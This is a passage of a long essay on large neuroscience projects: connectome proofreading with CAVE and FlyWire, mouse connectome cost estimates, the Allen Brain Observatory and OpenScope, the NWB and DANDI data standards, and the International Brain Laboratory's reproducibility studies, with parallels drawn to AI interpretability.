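With earlier tools, people usually finished proofreading the map and exported a fixed copy before analysing it. Proofreading a large dataset can take years. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Princeton and the Allen Institute built so that people could correct the map and use it at the same time.

The system divides the images into supervoxels, small clumps of image points that the tracing software has assigned to one cell. Each supervoxel is a node in a graph, and a line joins two nodes if they seem to belong to the same cell. A neuron is any set of nodes connected by these lines. A proofreader attaches a missing branch by adding a line.

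Separating two neurons is harder, because the software may have joined them by many lines. The proofreader clicks a few points on one neuron (call them *A*) and a few on the other (*B*). The program then looks for the weakest set of lines, *C*, whose removal leaves no path from *A* to *B*. In symbols, it minimises

Σ *w*(*e*), summed over every line *e* in *C*

where *w*(*e*) is the strength of the evidence that line *e* joins two parts of one cell. Computer scientists call this a minimum cut. Proofreaders don't need to know any of this, and only see two neurons come apart.

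The largest mouse dataset in the system has 112 billion supervoxels, so the program cannot recalculate everything after each edit. It sorts the supervoxels into small boxes inside larger boxes and updates only the boxes around the edit. In the mouse dataset, a typical merge takes the server about four seconds and a typical split about six. Edits take only about 1.6 times as long as in the fly dataset, although the mouse dataset is 67 times as large.

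Each edit can move thousands of synapses from one neuron to another. CAVE therefore ties each synapse to points in space instead of to named neurons. When a user looks up which cells a synapse connects, CAVE finds the neurons those points belonged to at the time the user has chosen. Because CAVE keeps the history of every edit, one scientist can publish an analysis while the map is still changing, and another can repeat it a year later on the same version.

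The original software was too expensive to run on datasets 50 to 100 times larger, so the engineers redesigned its storage and cut the cost by a factor of more than 6.5. By 2025, CAVE hosted five published datasets from flies, mice and a human, and more than 500 people had used it to make over 4 million edits. The fly map is mainly useful to people who study flies, but the editing software works for any connectome, so a grant for the software helped several projects at once.

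### Who did the work, and who got the credit

One of FlyWire's design principles, modelled on Wikipedia, is "Anyone is permitted to edit anything". But newcomers first had to take a tutorial and practise in the Sandbox, a full copy of the data where mistakes did no harm. They then had to pass a coordinator's test before they could edit the real map. Professional proofreaders practised on an average of more than 200 cells each, and trainers compared their results with versions they knew to be correct.

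Before publication, FlyWire was not open to everyone, but any fly laboratory could apply to join. Members could see each other's corrections immediately but had to keep unpublished work within the group. Murthy said people could do whatever science they wanted with the data if they helped to correct and label it.

Laboratories still had reason to worry that they might spend months correcting neurons and then see a competitor publish them. FlyWire required anyone who wanted to publish unreleased cells to get agreement from every laboratory that had identified them or made more than 10 per cent of the edits. If a laboratory didn't reply within a month, that could count as consent. A few hours or days of work might not earn authorship, but many days or months most likely would. If a contributor tried to block a paper, the other side could appeal to an advisory board. The terms of service also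 allowed FlyWire to publish each edit with the user's name and the time, which gave people evidence for their claims.

Openness also helped to catch mistakes. Three members noticed that a small structure, which normally differs between the two sides of a fly's brain, appeared to be on the wrong side. Somebody had flipped the images left to right during the original imaging. The team couldn't easily reverse the images by then, so it corrected the labels instead.

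Professional proofreaders corrected most of the cells in FlyWire's map, although headlines often mentioned citizen scientists. Laboratories began with the neurons they studied, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then worked through the rest. According to FlyWire, those teams and Bock's laboratory, by then at the University of Vermont, bought proofreading from two companies, ariadne.ai and SixEleven, which is based in Davao City in the Philippines. FlyWire also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons, and volunteers went on to write guides and useful add-ons. A project that hopes to copy FlyWire should probably budget for paid proofreaders rather than rely on volunteers alone.

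The size of that payroll depends on how long a neuron takes. The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists* gives about 19 minutes, from a 2021 paper on the platform. For 139,255 neurons this comes to some 44,000 hours, or 22 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Dorkenwald and colleagues got 33 because they counted edits instead. People made 3,013,513 edits, and the team estimated from timed tasks that each took 79 seconds on average:

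3,013,513 × 79 seconds ≈ 66,000 hours ≈ 33 person-years

This is about 22 edits and 28 minutes per neuron. Part of the difference probably comes from a later round of proofreading, when people checked many leftover pieces that needed only one to five edits. These edits took longer on average, presumably because a person has to inspect the cell before changing anything. The team calls its figure a rough estimate, and either number is good enough for planning.

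Seung has said that without AI the job would have taken nearly 50,000 person-years. That may be too high, because the CAVE paper says that correcting an automatic tracing is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing by hand, which would put the manual job at 330 to 3,300 person-years. Even 330 person-years would have been very hard to fund to map a fly's brain.

The map is accurate but incomplete. When expert proofreaders rechecked 826 neurons, the original versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume on a measure that accounts for both missing and wrongly added parts. However, more than half of the receiving ends of synapses are on twigs that nobody has yet attached to a neuron. Raising the attached share from 44.7 to 50 per cent would mean proofreading over 700,000 more fragments. The team decided that this was not worth doing by hand and that further gains would have to come from better images and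 software. The map already has nearly all connections of ten or more synapses.

### What a mouse would cost

MICrONS produced a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The images take up roughly a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes. Researchers recorded activity in the same tissue before slicing it, so users can compare what some of the neurons did with how they connect. The programme's former manager counts 12 companies that its researchers founded, with sales and stock listings worth $350 million so far. That is a good return for investors, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone learned about the brain.

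A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's, and each neuron is typically much bigger. The NIH has begun working towards a complete map through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, and the Allen Institute plans to reconstruct movement circuits in mice and monkeys. Schlegel and colleagues nevertheless called mapping the whole mouse brain "currently intractable" in 2024.

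Wellcome's 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimates that proofreading might take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Finishing in ten years would therefore require about 10,000 full-time proofreaders. At 2,000 hours a year, the estimate works out to just under three hours per neuron. This is plausible, since expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in a sample of human cortex, according to the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

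Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites Wellcome's estimates of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. If the proofreading estimate covers the same 100,000 person-years, each would cost $70,000 to $210,000. At those rates, the fly's 33 person-years would have cost roughly $2 million to $7 million, which several grants could cover together.

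Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts the same report for E11 Bio, the focused research organisation mentioned earlier. He puts proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14 billion to $30 billion, but gives the total as $7 billion to $21 billion. The stated total is probably correct, since it matches Schons's. Payne also lists $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning and tracing the images, so proofreading makes up between 86 and 95 per cent of the cost, or as much as 96 per cent if the annual figure is correct. The error therefore doesn't change his main point, that a cheaper microscope alone would save very little.

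Wellcome also expects the stages to need different kinds of organisation. Only a handful of centres in the world could image a whole mouse brain, but people in many places could work on the later software stages. The fly project divided its work in much the same way. This division might suit interpretability too, because few groups can run the largest open-weight models at full speed, but many more could study activations that others have recorded.

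### Colouring the neurons to avoid the proofreading

E11 Bio is trying to remove most of the proofreading. In an ordinary electron microscope image, every neuron is grey. If a thin branch disappears for a slice or two, and three similar branches appear after the gap, the software has to guess which one continues it. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives neurons something like a colour that stays the same along their whole length.

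Its scientists put genes into the brain that make each neuron produce a random combination of small protein tags. They stain the tissue for one tag after another and note which are present. With 18 tags, each either there or not, the number of possible combinations is

2¹⁸ = 262,144

Two fragments on either side of a gap probably belong to the same neuron if they carry the same combination, and the software should keep them apart if their combinations differ.

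Some neurons will share a barcode by chance. If all 262,144 combinations were equally common, each neuron in a mouse's brain would share its barcode with about 270 others. Most would be too far away to cause confusion, so the method could already help a great deal without giving every cell a unique code. Payne hopes to eventually reach billions of combinations, which would leave few neurons sharing a barcode.

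PRISM also replaces the electron microscope with expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a material that swells and pulls the structures inside it apart until they are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Payne expects this to provide similar detail at a tenth of the cost. Altogether, he predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could cost 100 times less and take five years. Based on the figures above, that would be roughly $80 million to $220 million. Later brains would be cheaper because the microscopes and methods would already exist, and he suggests tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps only $10 million.

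These are a developer's forecasts for its own product. The pilot study covered part of one region of a mouse brain, and the plan relied on increasing both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold every year. Payne himself expects people will always have to handle some difficult cases.

Tracing software can also reduce proofreading. Schons describes PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse's brain, which is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, would take about 7.4 million hours. Even if a person had to work for all of those hours, the total would be about 1/27 of the 200 million hours implied by Wellcome's estimate. Schons once found emulating a brain on a computer absurd, largely because of the cost of mapping one. He now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million.

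If he is right, anyone who had hired 10,000 proofreaders in 2023 would have wasted most of the money, which would have been better spent on tools that make proofreading unnecessary. Interpretability funders face a similar choice when deciding whether to pay people to check or label features by hand, since a better automatic method may soon do the same work.

### What fly researchers have done with the map

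Connectomics has always had sceptics. Even the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021), a sympathetic article about the push to map the mouse brain, concedes that what the connections mean "largely remains a mystery". Sceptics can also point to the worm, whose wiring has been known since 1986 but hasn't explained its behaviour.

The most direct reply from the fly is a simulation by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. They built a simple digital version of every neuron in the map and connected them as in the real brain. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, so they estimated them from the number of synapses. In simplified form, the input to neuron *j* is

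input*ⱼ* ∝ Σ*ᵢ* *sᵢ* *nᵢⱼ* *rᵢ*

where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, *rᵢ* is how fast neuron *i* is firing, and *sᵢ* is +1 if it excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them.

When the researchers fed a sugar signal into the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced some of what happens when a fly feeds or grooms itself, which is impressive given that its connections came almost entirely from photographs of dead tissue. But most of the simulated brain stayed silent, and the model can't reproduce flight, learning or courtship. Its rule for setting connection strengths is also crude. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

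More often, researchers use the map to decide which experiment to do next. Besides its large eyes, a fly has three tiny ones on top of its head, and little was known about the circuits behind them. Dorkenwald and colleagues followed the wiring from these tiny eyes to the neurons that control movement. Those neurons receive inhibition from the eye on their own side and excitation from the eye on the other, so they should respond to a difference in brightness between the two. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that the circuit makes the fly roll its head and body towards the light, a hypothesis precise enough to test in a living fly.

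Sung Soo Kim's laboratory in Santa Barbara studies the fly's internal compass, a ring-shaped structure that tracks direction. When he opened the laboratory in 2019, he wanted to know how visual signals reach the compass, so he trained his students to trace the neurons in FlyWire. By 2021 they had mapped about 70 per cent of the neurons that interested them. They used the finished circuit to predict which cells carry which information, and Kim told The Transmitter that they were no longer working "in the darkness."

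Many others now use the map as an ordinary reference work. *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward* and *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation*, both from 2025, use it to look up which neurons connect to the ones under study and by how many synapses. Such lookups may save more time in total than a simulated brain does, though they are less exciting.

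The FlyWire map covers one female fly at one moment, so it can't show how the wiring changes as an animal learns. It also omits the electrical synapses that link some neurons. Schlegel and colleagues found that strong connections in FlyWire largely matched those in the hemibrain, but they could not reliably find about a third of the hemibrain's cell types in the new map. Wellcome recommends that a mouse connectome come with many smaller maps of tissue in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules.

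The sceptics are right that wiring alone does not explain a brain, but the map has been very useful to people who already had a question and a way to test the answer. Adding the missing connection strengths would probably not be enough to explain a brain either. Interpretability researchers already have the connection strengths for every open-weight model and still can't explain most of what such a model does.

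## What did dedicated institutes and open data standards add?

Connectome researchers can spend years correcting a map because the tissue is dead and its wiring no longer changes. Activity in a living brain is harder to survey. The same neuron may respond differently to the same picture a minute later, so researchers need many animals and many repeats under identical conditions. University laboratories rarely work this way, since each usually has its own question and equipment. The Allen Institute hired a large staff to run these standardized experiments and made the data freely available.

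### From atlases to an observatory

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute in 2003 and had given it $500 million by 2016, according to GeekWire. In *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex* (2016), Christof Koch, then its president, put its staff at 310 and its budget for the year at $75 million. He described its culture as somewhere between a university and a biotech start-up, with a handful of large projects.

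The institute became known for the Allen Mouse Brain Atlas, published in 2007, which maps where genes are active in the brain. Later surveys covered long-range connections and the electrical behaviour of individual cells. Its scientists also averaged 1,675 mouse brains into a standard three-dimensional map of 320 million tiny cubes, so that laboratories can give a neuron's position in the same coordinates. Astronomers have always had this advantage. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, by the institute's de Vries, Siegle and Koch, says that having only one sky is part of the reason astronomers share data more easily.

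The Allen Brain Observatory applied the same approach to neural activity. Staff operated on each mouse, located its visual areas and got it used to the apparatus. They then recorded its neurons while it watched three hours of images over three sessions. The images included moving stripes, scattered spots, photographs and a clip from the film *Touch of Evil*. The mouse's head stayed still, but the mouse was free to run on a disc. Afterwards, staff imaged the whole brain to locate the recorded cells.

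The first release, in July 2016, included data from 25 mice and took about 100 staff. The finished surveys cover more than 63,000 neurons filmed under a microscope and more than 40,000 recorded with Neuropixels, the probe the institute had helped pay for. The team had no particular hypothesis to test and released the data before publishing its own analysis.

Koch's figures work out to about $240,000 per employee, so 100 people would cost about $24 million a year. This estimate is rough because some of them may also have worked on other projects. Still, it is more than four times the original budget for the first Neuropixels probe, and the institute had to pay it every year.

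### Staff who stay

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments in a university laboratory. They leave after a few years and need their own papers to get their next job. Koch, Svoboda and colleagues (2022) argue in *Next-generation brain observatories* that these short stays make it hard to keep thorough records and control quality.

At the Observatory, engineers, research associates and project managers worked alongside the scientists. Everyone followed the same procedures, and data had to pass quality checks before release. Koch and colleagues expect professional staff to produce better data than a small laboratory, and much faster. This seems likely, but it is a forecast rather than a measured difference, and several of the people making it work for the institute.

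Sharing credit is harder in science than in a company because scientific careers depend so heavily on authorship, and only one person on a team of 100 can be the first author of a paper. In 2016, Koch and Allan Jones, then the chief executive, drew on their experience to recommend agreeing on specific goals, making decisions openly and aiming for "a maximal sharing of both responsibilities and credit", as quoted by GeekWire.

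De Vries and colleagues offer more specific lessons. The institute had built a website with summary plots for every cell. It was expensive to develop, and most users preferred to analyse the data in their own software, so the team did not build one for the later survey. Releasing both raw and processed data was a good decision, because people who write spike-sorting programs need the raw voltages and most other users do not. The team regrets not giving the datasets DOIs (permanent identifiers that papers can cite) from the start.

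### Borrowing the institute's staff

Most neuroscientists can't hire 100 people, but they can apply to have the Allen Institute run an experiment for them through a programme called OpenScope. The programme is modelled on observatories, where astronomers propose what to observe and staff operate the telescope. The institute took advice from Hilton Lewis, the director of the Keck Observatory in Hawaii, when setting it up.

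Anyone who doesn't work for the Allen Institute can apply to OpenScope, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *The Allen Institute Invites Proposals for OpenScope*. Reviewers judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them. If they accept one, the institute's staff do the surgery, train the mice and make the recordings. On its *OpenScope* page, the institute promises the applicants first and last authorship and at least a year with the data before the public gets it. Applicants pay nothing, because an NIH grant covers the experiments. The Paul G. Allen Family Foundation and the Falconwood Foundation had paid to set up the underlying platform.

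These terms handle credit more simply than FlyWire's publication rules do. The applicants provide the idea and lead the paper, while the staff need the credit less because they have permanent jobs.

One OpenScope round of four projects included a study of how psilocybin changes the activity of individual cells, according to SciTechDaily. But OpenScope is small for a facility that serves the whole world. It had 11 public datasets by 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started*, and it took no new applications that year.

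By then, OpenScope was working on one experiment that many laboratories had designed together. Reviewers had noticed that many proposals concerned predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and reacts mainly to its mistakes. In the simplest version, the error is

*e* = *s* − *p*

where *s* is the signal that arrives and *p* is the prediction. A neuron can report a positive error by firing more. It can report a negative one by firing less, but only if it was already firing fairly often. If it is nearly silent to begin with, the brain may need a separate group of neurons for negative errors.

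Experimenters can surprise a mouse by showing it a different picture in a repeated series, leaving out a picture it expects, or breaking the link between its movement and what it sees. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues propose to compare several kinds of surprise in mice and primates, using both microscopes and electrodes, to find out whether the brain handles them all in the same way.

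Jérôme Lecoq, one of OpenScope's founders, describes how scientists designed an experiment together in The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing*. He and his colleagues planned a workshop for a conference in 2024 but realised that a single discussion would not be enough to design an experiment. Months before the workshop, they started a literature review in a shared online document that anyone could edit. More than 50 scientists joined over a year. When contributors weren't sure what a paper meant, they tagged its authors, who often replied. The group made more than 1,900 comments and at one point had to copy the document because it had reached the software's limit.

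Recordings began in April 2025, and the team posted some of them publicly within weeks. At the time of Lecoq's account, the team had only pilot data, too little to know whether the experiment would decide between the theories. But its members had agreed beforehand on which measurements were missing, something laboratories with competing theories seldom do.

An AI company could run a similar programme for a closed model. Outside researchers would propose experiments, and the company's staff would run them and return the results without releasing the weights. The applicants would have to trust the staff, as OpenScope's applicants do, but a company may have more reason than a research institute to dislike an embarrassing result.

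### A common file and a place to put it

Two laboratories can use the same probe but save their data in different formats. In 2014 the Allen Institute, Janelia, the Kavli Foundation, GE and INCF (an international organisation for neuroscience data) started Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) to create a common format. INCF's *New paper about the Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) standards effort* (2022) describes eight years of work on the format and the software around it. The MGH Institute of Health Professions compares the format to MP4, which lets the same video play on many devices.

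An NWB file should hold everything about one recording session. It is organised like a set of folders, with raw signals kept apart from processed ones. A file from the Observatory contains the spike times or brightness of each cell, what was on the screen at each moment, and the mouse's running speed and pupil size. Laboratories can add extensions for data that the standard doesn't cover.

The NWB standard specifies where data go better than it specifies what they mean. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) points out that NWB has a standard table for the trials in an experiment, but each laboratory names the columns itself. A column called "trial_outcome" might record whether the mouse chose correctly or whether it got a reward, and these can differ. Standard hook points in AI models have a similar limit, since their names don't indicate what the activations represent.

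DANDI is the main public archive for NWB files. The US National Institute of Mental Health supports its development, and Amazon lists it in its registry of open data, according to AWS's *Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration (DANDI)*. Anyone can download the files without an Amazon account. DANDI holds more than 450 neurophysiology datasets, up from about 100 in 2022, according to Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2026*. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* (Gillon, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the archive held nearly a petabyte by mid-2025.

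One Neuropixels session at the Observatory produces about 1.2 terabytes of raw data, and users often complained about slow downloads. Many would do better to analyse the data where it is stored. But de Vries and colleagues warn that a careless user could spend a laboratory's whole annual budget on a single long analysis in the cloud. They also worry that one company could come to control the storage of the field's data, and they recommend a parallel system run by scientists.

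### Why laboratories were slow to adopt the standard

More than ten years after the start of NWB, *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* (2025) still calls neuroscience largely a "cottage industry" and the adoption of its data standards inconsistent. One reason is that turning a laboratory's files into valid NWB often takes a dedicated programmer, as De Vries and colleagues concede. The laboratory has to do this work, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it. Gillon and colleagues expect established laboratories to find the change much harder than new ones, which can use the format from the start. They suggest that manufacturers standardise the recording equipment itself, which would save scientists most of the work. Open Ephys, one of the two programs available to Neuropixels users, can already save recordings as NWB.

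A laboratory that shares data may get little credit for it. Janelia's GENIE team released a dataset for testing how well a program infers spikes from a calcium sensor's fluorescence. Google Scholar tracked only five citations to the dataset, but De Vries and colleagues estimated that more than 100 publications had probably used it. Many cited only the original research paper or the archive, and others did not mention the source.

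The NWB standard also kept changing, and even a well-funded institute can cause trouble for its users when it adopts a new version. When the Allen Institute updated its first Neuropixels files to the latest version of NWB, older copies of its own software could no longer read them.

Some neuroscientists also doubted the case for NWB. The journal *eLife* rejected the first version of the NWB developers' paper, *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*. The reviewers liked the aim but thought the manuscript read like an advertisement and lacked a fair comparison with other formats. The journal published a later version in 2022.

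Brain-imaging researchers had a similar experience with their standard, BIDS. Large databanks did not adopt it early on, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS)* (2023), because the people running big projects wanted quick solutions and a community standard develops slowly. Other researchers later had to convert some of those collections to BIDS, and so many conversion tools appeared that newcomers struggled to choose between them. The paper recommends that funders require large data projects to use community standards. NWB had an easier start in one respect, because one of its founders, the Allen Institute, was also a major producer of data.

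AI agents may eventually do much of the conversion. Zhang and Branson gave two coding agents the data, code and text of eight mouse studies and asked them to convert each dataset to one simple format. Each agent tried each study three times. Every attempt produced a file that ran, but only 11 of the 48 passed all the automatic checks against a human expert's version, and none of the six attempts at the Allen Institute's imaging data did.

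The worst mistakes were easy to miss. In one attempt, the agent averaged the Allen data over such long intervals that much of the change in activity disappeared, which made the final analysis look more accurate than the expert's. The checks could penalise harmless choices, such as using seconds instead of minutes, so two people graded the individual steps as well. They found that the agents got most steps right but rarely a whole conversion. Newer models and different instructions helped, but no combination that Zhang and Branson tried removed all the errors.

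Agents have improved since then, so converting old files by hand may soon be as poor a use of money as mass proofreading. Good notes will still be worth paying for, because an agent can't recover a detail that nobody wrote down.

### How much people reuse the data

The best figures on reuse come from the Observatory. De Vries and colleagues found 104 papers and preprints by the end of 2022 that contained new analyses of its two main datasets, with first authors at 50 institutions. If the Observatory cost $24 million a year from 2016 to 2019, each paper cost a little under $1 million. This figure leaves out the institute's own discoveries and everything published since 2022, so it understates what the money produced.

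Some of these papers answered questions that nobody at the institute had planned to ask. The Neuropixels probes had to pass through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to reach the visual areas below the cortex, and at least three groups used the recordings from there. One found that brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus coincide with stronger links between it and the whole cortex. Another group, which studied vision, found that a neuron's response to a striped pattern stays weaker for up to 22 seconds after the animal sees the pattern once.

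Other people used the data to test software. The developers of the SpikeInterface package ran six spike-sorting programs on the same recording. More than 1,000 of the supposed neurons appeared in only one program's output, and just 73 appeared in five or more. Simulations suggested that most of the cells found by only one program were not real. This comparison needed the raw voltages, which few laboratories would have had the means to publish.

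The evidence is weaker for open data in general. De Vries and colleagues also examined CRCNS, an archive that a single laboratory started in 2008 with no rules on format. Based on the archive's list of publications, other researchers had reused 28 of its 150 datasets at least once, and only four more than ten times. These counts probably miss some papers because people often cite data poorly, but the difference between CRCNS and the Observatory is large enough to suggest that reuse takes more than uploading files. The Observatory also had detailed documentation, its own software, tutorials and staff who answered questions.

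There is no comparable count for DANDI as a whole, but there are good individual examples. Adkisson's *Unraveling Anesthesia's Effect on Brain Activity* describes two teams that studied anaesthesia with the same dataset. Benjamin Dichter, whose company works on NWB and DANDI, writes in The Transmitter that comparatively few researchers use the open data available. His financial interest in both projects makes the admission more convincing. He blames a lack of awareness, technical difficulty and a culture that values new data more highly, and he runs a free summer school on reusing old data.

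De Vries and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who were mostly enthusiastic. But all eight had published papers with the data, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who tried to use the data and gave up.

### Who chooses, and what if they choose badly?

Paul Allen's money let a few people decide that mouse vision deserved a survey on this scale. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, argued in the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* (2016) that small groups are more flexible and creative, especially early in a project. Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget wanted medium-sized collaborations that scientists would organise from the bottom up.

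Fairhall later joined OpenScope's steering committee, and she, Mainen and Pouget all signed Koch and colleagues' 2022 proposal for more observatories. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since the proposal presents observatories as an addition to ordinary laboratories, which would supply the ideas and do the follow-up experiments. OpenScope's anonymous review also gives outsiders some say in what the institute studies, but not much, because the programme accepts only a few projects.

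Clay Reid, who planned the Observatory with Koch, was uneasy about who gets to take part in large projects. In the interview *From connectomes to projectomes*, he said that the young scientists who join them are "still the 1%", very successful people who happen to have the right technique.

Another objection is that the institute collected the data before anyone knew what question to answer with it. The hippocampus studies are a good reply, but the Observatory's mice only watched a screen, so its first two surveys can't show what neurons do when an animal makes a choice. Several users asked for different images and wanted the community to help choose them. Koch and colleagues accept that a facility loses the savings of scale if it allows any species and any task, but interests few people if it is too standardised.

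Heavy reuse can also cause problems. In one area of brain imaging, a large proportion of papers relied on people's responses to the same 92 pictures. *Overfitting the literature to one set of stimuli and data* (2021) warns that the results may hold only for those pictures. Results can also depend on the recording method. The Allen Institute's scientists found substantial differences between its microscope and Neuropixels data from the same brain areas, which disappeared only after they accounted for each method's biases.

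Marius Schneider and colleagues' study of how brain areas synchronise shows a sensible way to use open data. They first used the Allen recordings to test whether one visual area simply inherits its rhythm from another. The data supported the idea, so they checked it by making their own recordings and silencing the cortex. As they had predicted, the synchrony did not change. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent much more cheaply, by finding an effect in a popular model and then checking it in one that nobody has used to develop the method.

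## What did the International Brain Laboratory learn about running a consortium?

The Allen Institute gets comparable recordings by having one staff follow one set of procedures in one place. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) wanted the same consistency from independent university laboratories in several countries, each with its own head, staff and interests. Its members also treated the organisation as an experiment and published what went wrong, so there is better evidence about it than about most consortia.

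### One task for everyone

When laboratories use different tasks and methods, their results are hard to combine. If one laboratory finds signs of a decision in the cortex and another finds none in the midbrain, the difference may come from the brain or only from the methods. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) proposed to avoid this problem by having twenty-one laboratories agree on a single task for mice. The experimental laboratories would use the same equipment and protocols, record from different parts of the brain and pool everything in one database. Theorists, who made up about half the teams, would help plan the experiments from the start.

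The Simons Foundation gave the IBL $10 million and Wellcome gave it £10 million, according to NeuroBriefs' *What Happens When You Get 80 Neuroscientists to Actually Agree on Something* (2026). The total was about $23 million at 2017 exchange rates, roughly what the 100 people behind the Allen Brain Observatory would have cost for one year. This comparison understates the IBL's cost, because universities presumably paid most of the professors and the Simons Foundation is still paying for the project's engineers.

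Choosing the task caused heated arguments. Theorists wanted something complex that would give them rich data, while experimentalists knew how hard it is to train mice in one laboratory, let alone a dozen. The two groups settled on a fairly simple task with one complication.

A mouse with its head fixed in place looks at a screen. A striped pattern appears on the left or right, and the mouse turns a Lego wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of sweetened water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a mistake. The pattern is sometimes bold, sometimes faint and sometimes invisible. After the first 90 trials, it appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, and the favoured side switches without warning every 20 to 100 trials. A mouse that can't see the pattern should therefore choose the side where it has appeared more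 often recently.

### Getting the mice to behave alike

The first few laboratories to try the task got very different results, according to the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research*. A working group listed about 50 factors that might be responsible, and members spent six months standardizing the laboratories. Ines Laranjeira, a technician, noticed that mice in different laboratories were eating different food, which could affect how hard they worked for a reward. The problems went away once everyone used the same food, although members had changed several other things at the same time. Anne Churchland, a founding member, writes in The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport* that mice bred in-house also behaved differently from mice bought directly from the supplier.

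*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) reports results from seven laboratories. Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 learned a basic version of the task, in which neither side was favoured, and together made 5 million choices. Learning took from 3 to 59 days, and mice in some laboratories learned faster than in others.

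Once the mice had learned the task, they performed the same in every laboratory. The team trained a simple program to predict each mouse's laboratory from its performance on the task. The program was right 12 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. It did better than chance when the team gave it the laboratory's time zone, which showed that it could use informative data.

The mice also seem to have used similar strategies. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues modelled the chance that a mouse turns the wheel for a pattern on the right as

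*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

*z* = stimulus + previous choice + habitual bias + favoured side

and fitted the size of each term to the mouse's own choices. The larger *z* is, the more likely the mouse is to choose right. A bold pattern on the right added more than 3 to *z*, which by itself gives a 95 per cent chance of choosing right. The previous choice added less than 0.5 on average. The model predicted about 82 per cent of choices in the full task, and the fitted values were similar across laboratories.

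Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues concede that they chose many details of the protocol by intuition and don't know which ones matter. Another laboratory that wants the same results has to copy the whole protocol or risk leaving out a detail that matters.

### Getting the recordings to match

Besides comparable behaviour, the IBL had to show that recordings from different laboratories were interchangeable. Members therefore put a Neuropixels probe into the same spot in every mouse's brain, whatever else they recorded. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 121 of these recordings from ten laboratories.

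The International Brain Laboratory called a measurement reproducible if it varied no more between laboratories than within them. To test this, its researchers shuffled the laboratory labels many times and checked whether the differences between laboratories were bigger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

The IBL had to discard about a third of its recordings before starting its analysis, which left 82. Of those discarded, 18 were incomplete because of hardware failures or problems with imaging the brain afterwards, 16 failed quality checks, and in 5 the mouse had done fewer than 400 trials. The quality checks use ten criteria called RIGOR, which the IBL has published with code so that other laboratories can use them. For example, a recording needs at least one good neuron for every ten channels and background noise below 40 microvolts. A person judges four of the criteria by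 eye, including whether the brain drifted against the probe. Of the 16 recordings that failed on quality, people caught 14 by eye and the automatic measures caught 2.

In the remaining recordings, nearly all basic measures, such as the number of neurons and how fast they fired, were reproducible. The neurons' activity during the task was less reproducible. In one visual area, the share of neurons that responded when the pattern appeared differed between laboratories, because it was unusually high in all four mice from one laboratory. In the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, some measures of how strongly neurons responded were also not reproducible. Results were more reproducible when the team used a neuron's whole pattern of responses or combined many neurons.

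These failures matter because neuroscientists often use the share of responsive neurons to decide what a brain region does. Gillon and colleagues also point to the IBL's finding that different analyses of the same recordings can lead to different conclusions. Interpretability researchers face this problem too, because they also have to choose an analysis.

Probes also entered the brain an average of 0.36 millimetres from the intended point, and some missed a target region completely. Banga and colleagues found almost no relationship between this error and brain size, which Churchland partly blames for it. They think a more likely cause is that the skull landmarks surgeons use don't line up precisely with the brain underneath. A single laboratory would have had trouble discovering this from its own few animals.

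The most useful result for a funder is probably the comparison with the Allen Institute. Banga and colleagues ran the institute's recordings through their own software and found no significant difference from their own recordings in the number of good neurons per channel. Three people then rated 100 recordings from both sources without knowing which were which, and their ratings showed no systematic difference either. So, contrary to what Koch and colleagues expected, ordinary laboratories can apparently match an institute's data quality if they have common procedures, engineering support and the discipline to throw out bad recordings.

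### The brain-wide map

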